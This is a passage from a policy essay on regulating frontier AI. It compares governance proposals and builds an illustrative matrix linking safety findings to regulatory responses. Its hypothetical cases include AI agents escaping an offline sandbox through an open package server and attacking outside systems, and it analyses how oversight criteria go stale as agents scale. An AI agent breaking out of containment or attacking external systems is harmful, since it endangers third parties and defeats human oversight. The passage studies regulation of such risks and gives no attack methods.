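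OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If the centre missed its deadline, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

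OpenAI reasonably worries that an understaffed agency could hold up useful products for months. But its rule makes the public bear the consequences of a staff shortage, which is most likely when several powerful models arrive at once. ARI's rule shifts those consequences to developers, who are better able to bear them and would then have a strong interest in a well-funded regulator.

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could keep up. He would let developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises, in return for protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Several bodies could try different methods. Developers might then look for the most lenient body, so Ball includes safeguards against this. He also argues for regulating companies instead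 of individual models, because developers update models almost weekly and any threshold for "frontier" models soon covers ordinary ones. This is a good argument for attaching findings to the developer, whether the regulator is public or private.

### A draft matrix

None of these proposals includes a complete table matching findings to responses, so the matrix below is an original illustration that no regulator has adopted. It extends the four levels from the invented case of the open package server. A model's score is the share of 100 simulated break-ins it completes, and the law in this example requires request filters and identity checks for any model that scores 60% or more.

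| Level | What puts a finding there | Normal response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lapse that left every safeguard working, such as a late report | The developer repairs it within 90 days |
| 2 | A safeguard failed or was missing for a model scoring below 60% | The regulator inspects the repair within three weeks |
| 3 | The same, for a model scoring from 60% to 89% | The developer stops the affected activity until an outside expert confirms that the safeguards work |
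| 4 | The same, for a model scoring 90% or more, or any finding that involves serious harm outside the company | The regulator halts development of the model |

Five further rules complete it:

- If a score's margin of error reaches into a higher level, the higher level applies.
- Three findings at one level within twelve months count as one finding at the next level, unless the developer shows that they had different causes.
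- One named senior official can strengthen a response immediately, but softening it takes a second official's agreement.
- The regulator publishes its reasons for every deviation within 30 days.
- The matrix expires after twelve months. If there is no replacement, officials decide case by case but can't go below the old response.

### Three findings, three methods

In the first finding, the open package server gave supposedly offline agents internet access for nine days. This version involves 20 agents, and their model scores 40%.

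The second finding concerns a model due for release in ten days without filters or identity checks. It completes 55 of the 100 break-ins. With only 100 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so its true score could plausibly be from 45% to 65%. The tests can't show that it is below the threshold.

The third finding is a set of three late incident reports from one developer. The law allows 72 hours, and the reports arrived after five, six and nine days. None of the incidents caused harm, and the same understaffed team handled all three.

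| Finding | Draft matrix | Pure discretion | Capability threshold at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open package server | Level 2: inspection within three weeks | Anything from a letter to a halt in testing | No response |
| Model scoring 55% | Level 3: no release until an expert confirms the safeguards | More tests, a limited release, a delay or nothing | Safeguards before release if doubt counts as crossing, otherwise nothing |
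| Three late reports | Level 2: inspection of the reporting system | Anything from a telephone call to a full investigation | No response |

The discretion column gives ranges because two sensible officials could choose differently. One might rate the package server finding on what the agents did, the other on what they could have done. Under the matrix, the rating depends on what the model could do. The capability threshold triggers no response because the model's score is too low. Ortega's regime would miss this finding too, since it covers models only after public release.

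The outcome for the second finding depends on who bears the burden of proof. The matrix makes the developer wait because of the doubt, and so does a threshold with a precautionary rule, as OpenAI's treatment of Astra showed. If the threshold requires a measured score of 60%, the developer releases the model in ten days without safeguards. An official with discretion could ask for 300 more attempts, which would halve the margin of error to about 5 points. If the model still scored 55%, the margin would just reach the threshold, so the extra attempts might settle very little. ARI's plan would probably stop the release, while OpenAI's would let the developer go ahead after publishing the evaluation and its response.

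Aggregation matters for the late reports because each one alone is a level 1 lapse, and an official who judged them separately might never connect them. Under the matrix, together they lead to an inspection because the developer can't show that they had different causes. The sample fines in the RAND study would total $300,000 to $1.5 million, but only if the developer first failed to follow a correction plan. An experienced supervisor might do better than either approach by asking after the second report why the team was so slow.

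### The same findings nine months later

Suppose nobody revises the matrix for nine months. Developers have meanwhile learned to run agents in large groups that share what they discover, but the test still measures one agent at a time. The three findings come in again, with the same scores and the same delays. The first differs only in that the open server now gives internet access to 1,000 agents instead of 20.

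As a rough illustration, suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of attacking an outside system, and 40% of attacks succeed. Over nine days, 20 agents would cause an average of 0.0072 successful break-ins (20 × 9 × 0.0001 × 0.4), and 1,000 agents would cause 0.36. The chance of at least one break-in rises from under 1% to about 30%. This doesn't count any advantage the agents would gain from sharing discoveries.

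| Finding | Draft matrix | Pure discretion | Capability threshold at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open package server | Level 2 again, which is now too weak | A halt if the official asks how many agents ran, otherwise as before | Still no response |
| Model scoring 55% | Level 3 again, but the required safeguards may be too weak | Depends on whether the official knows about the new groups | As before |
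| Three late reports | Level 2 again, but only after the third | An earlier visit if the official sees the growing danger | Still no response |

The significance criteria fail first. They leave out the number of agents, so the person rating the server finding can follow every instruction and still assign the wrong level.

The response times fail next, because if the developer's repair doesn't work, the server may stay open for another three weeks until the inspection. That delay added about a 2% chance of a break-in with 20 agents, but it adds more than 50% with 1,000. The aggregation rule has a similar weakness, since a regulator that waits for a third late report may miss the chance to contain the first incident.

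The rule about doubt only partly works. It still stops the model that scores 55%, but it doesn't stop one that scores 45%, with a margin of error from 35% to 55%, even if that model is now more dangerous than a 60% model was when the regulator wrote the matrix. A margin of error allows for chance variation in the test but not for a change in what the score means, so Raman and colleagues' wider margin of safety would help.

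The deviation procedure and the expiry date would still work, because neither depends on a score. But officials would have to depart from the matrix for nearly every finding that involved a large group of agents. The matrix would then no longer work as a presumption, and the regulator would be using discretion while doing extra paperwork.

As in the drift calculation, discretion works better only if the official notices what has changed. This is the best argument for Wills's standing supervisors, who would probably hear about such a change in a routine meeting long before it appeared in a revised table.

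### Four possible repairs

Scheduled revision is the obvious remedy, but the draft's one-year life is much too long under three assumptions: each level covers a tenfold range of danger, as the middle bands of the NRC's reactor scale do; findings are spread evenly within each level on a logarithmic scale; and the danger behind a given score doubles every four months. That danger would grow tenfold in about 13 months. The matrix would rate about 23% of findings below the top level too low after three months, 45% after six and 90% after twelve. Setting every boundary at half the intended danger would gain four months, but some findings would get too strong a response at first.

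A regulator can revise its levels on schedule without having found a better way to measure danger. Frequent revisions also give companies more chances to lobby, and a developer that expects stricter levels in July has a reason to release its model in June. ARI would reduce the lobbying problem by forbidding any revision that lowers the existing margin of safety. Brundage and colleagues' rule for audit conclusions suggests that a level 2 rating could also state that it assumes no more than 50 agents, and lapse as soon as the developer runs more. Someone still has to choose the right assumptions, and few people would have thought to limit the number of agents before groups of agents existed.

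A more thorough fix is for regulators to replace scores with criteria tied to harm. Level 3, for example, might begin at a 1% chance of a serious outside break-in. The server finding would then have been at level 2 the first time and at level 3 or higher the second. Regulators would need to revise these criteria less often, because a 1% chance of harm means the same in any year.

But nobody knows how likely an agent is to attack. If one official assumes a chance of 1 in 1,000 per day and another assumes 1 in 100,000, their estimates for the original 20 agents are about 7% and 0.07%. The pessimist's estimate for the first case would even be higher than the optimist's estimate for the second, which is 3.5%. This much disagreement would remove the matrix's advantage over discretion. The regulator could make ratings consistent by publishing one attack rate for everyone to use, but if that rate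 was wrong, every rating would be wrong in the same direction. A sensible compromise would be to use scores for routine cases and require a harm estimate whenever the developer has changed how it runs its models.

Interim measures would deal with slow ratings. As soon as an official saw the server finding, the developer would have to pause similar tests for 72 hours while the regulator decided the level. The official might notice the thousand agents even on a rough first look. If not, the pause would still delay the developer's test of a stronger model, planned for Monday.

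Developers would pay for many false alarms. If only one alarm in ten is real and a pause costs $2 million a day, ten three-day pauses cost $60 million, so they are worth it only if they prevent more than that amount of harm in the one real case. That seems likely for a break-in at a hospital network and doubtful for most test failures. A developer close to a release date may also accept whatever the regulator wants just to restart its tests, and the regulator then never has to prove its rating. A short, automatic time limit is the best protection, though officials who can't rate a finding in three days will be tempted to impose another pause.

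Publishing deviations from the table would help the regulator discover when it is out of date. If officials strengthen the response to every finding that involves large groups of agents, the pattern will show in the records within a few months, and outsiders can ask why the criteria haven't changed. The NRC improved its manual this way. Publication also makes it harder for officials to be lenient with one company without anyone noticing.

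But officials who know their reasons will be public may follow the matrix when they shouldn't, because a published rule is easier to defend than a judgement that turns out badly. Developers will also read every softened response and ask for the same treatment, so a few generous exceptions could become a second, unwritten matrix. The regulator could publish its reasons but delay details that would help an attacker. It could do little to hide which company was involved, since with half a dozen developers most readers would guess.
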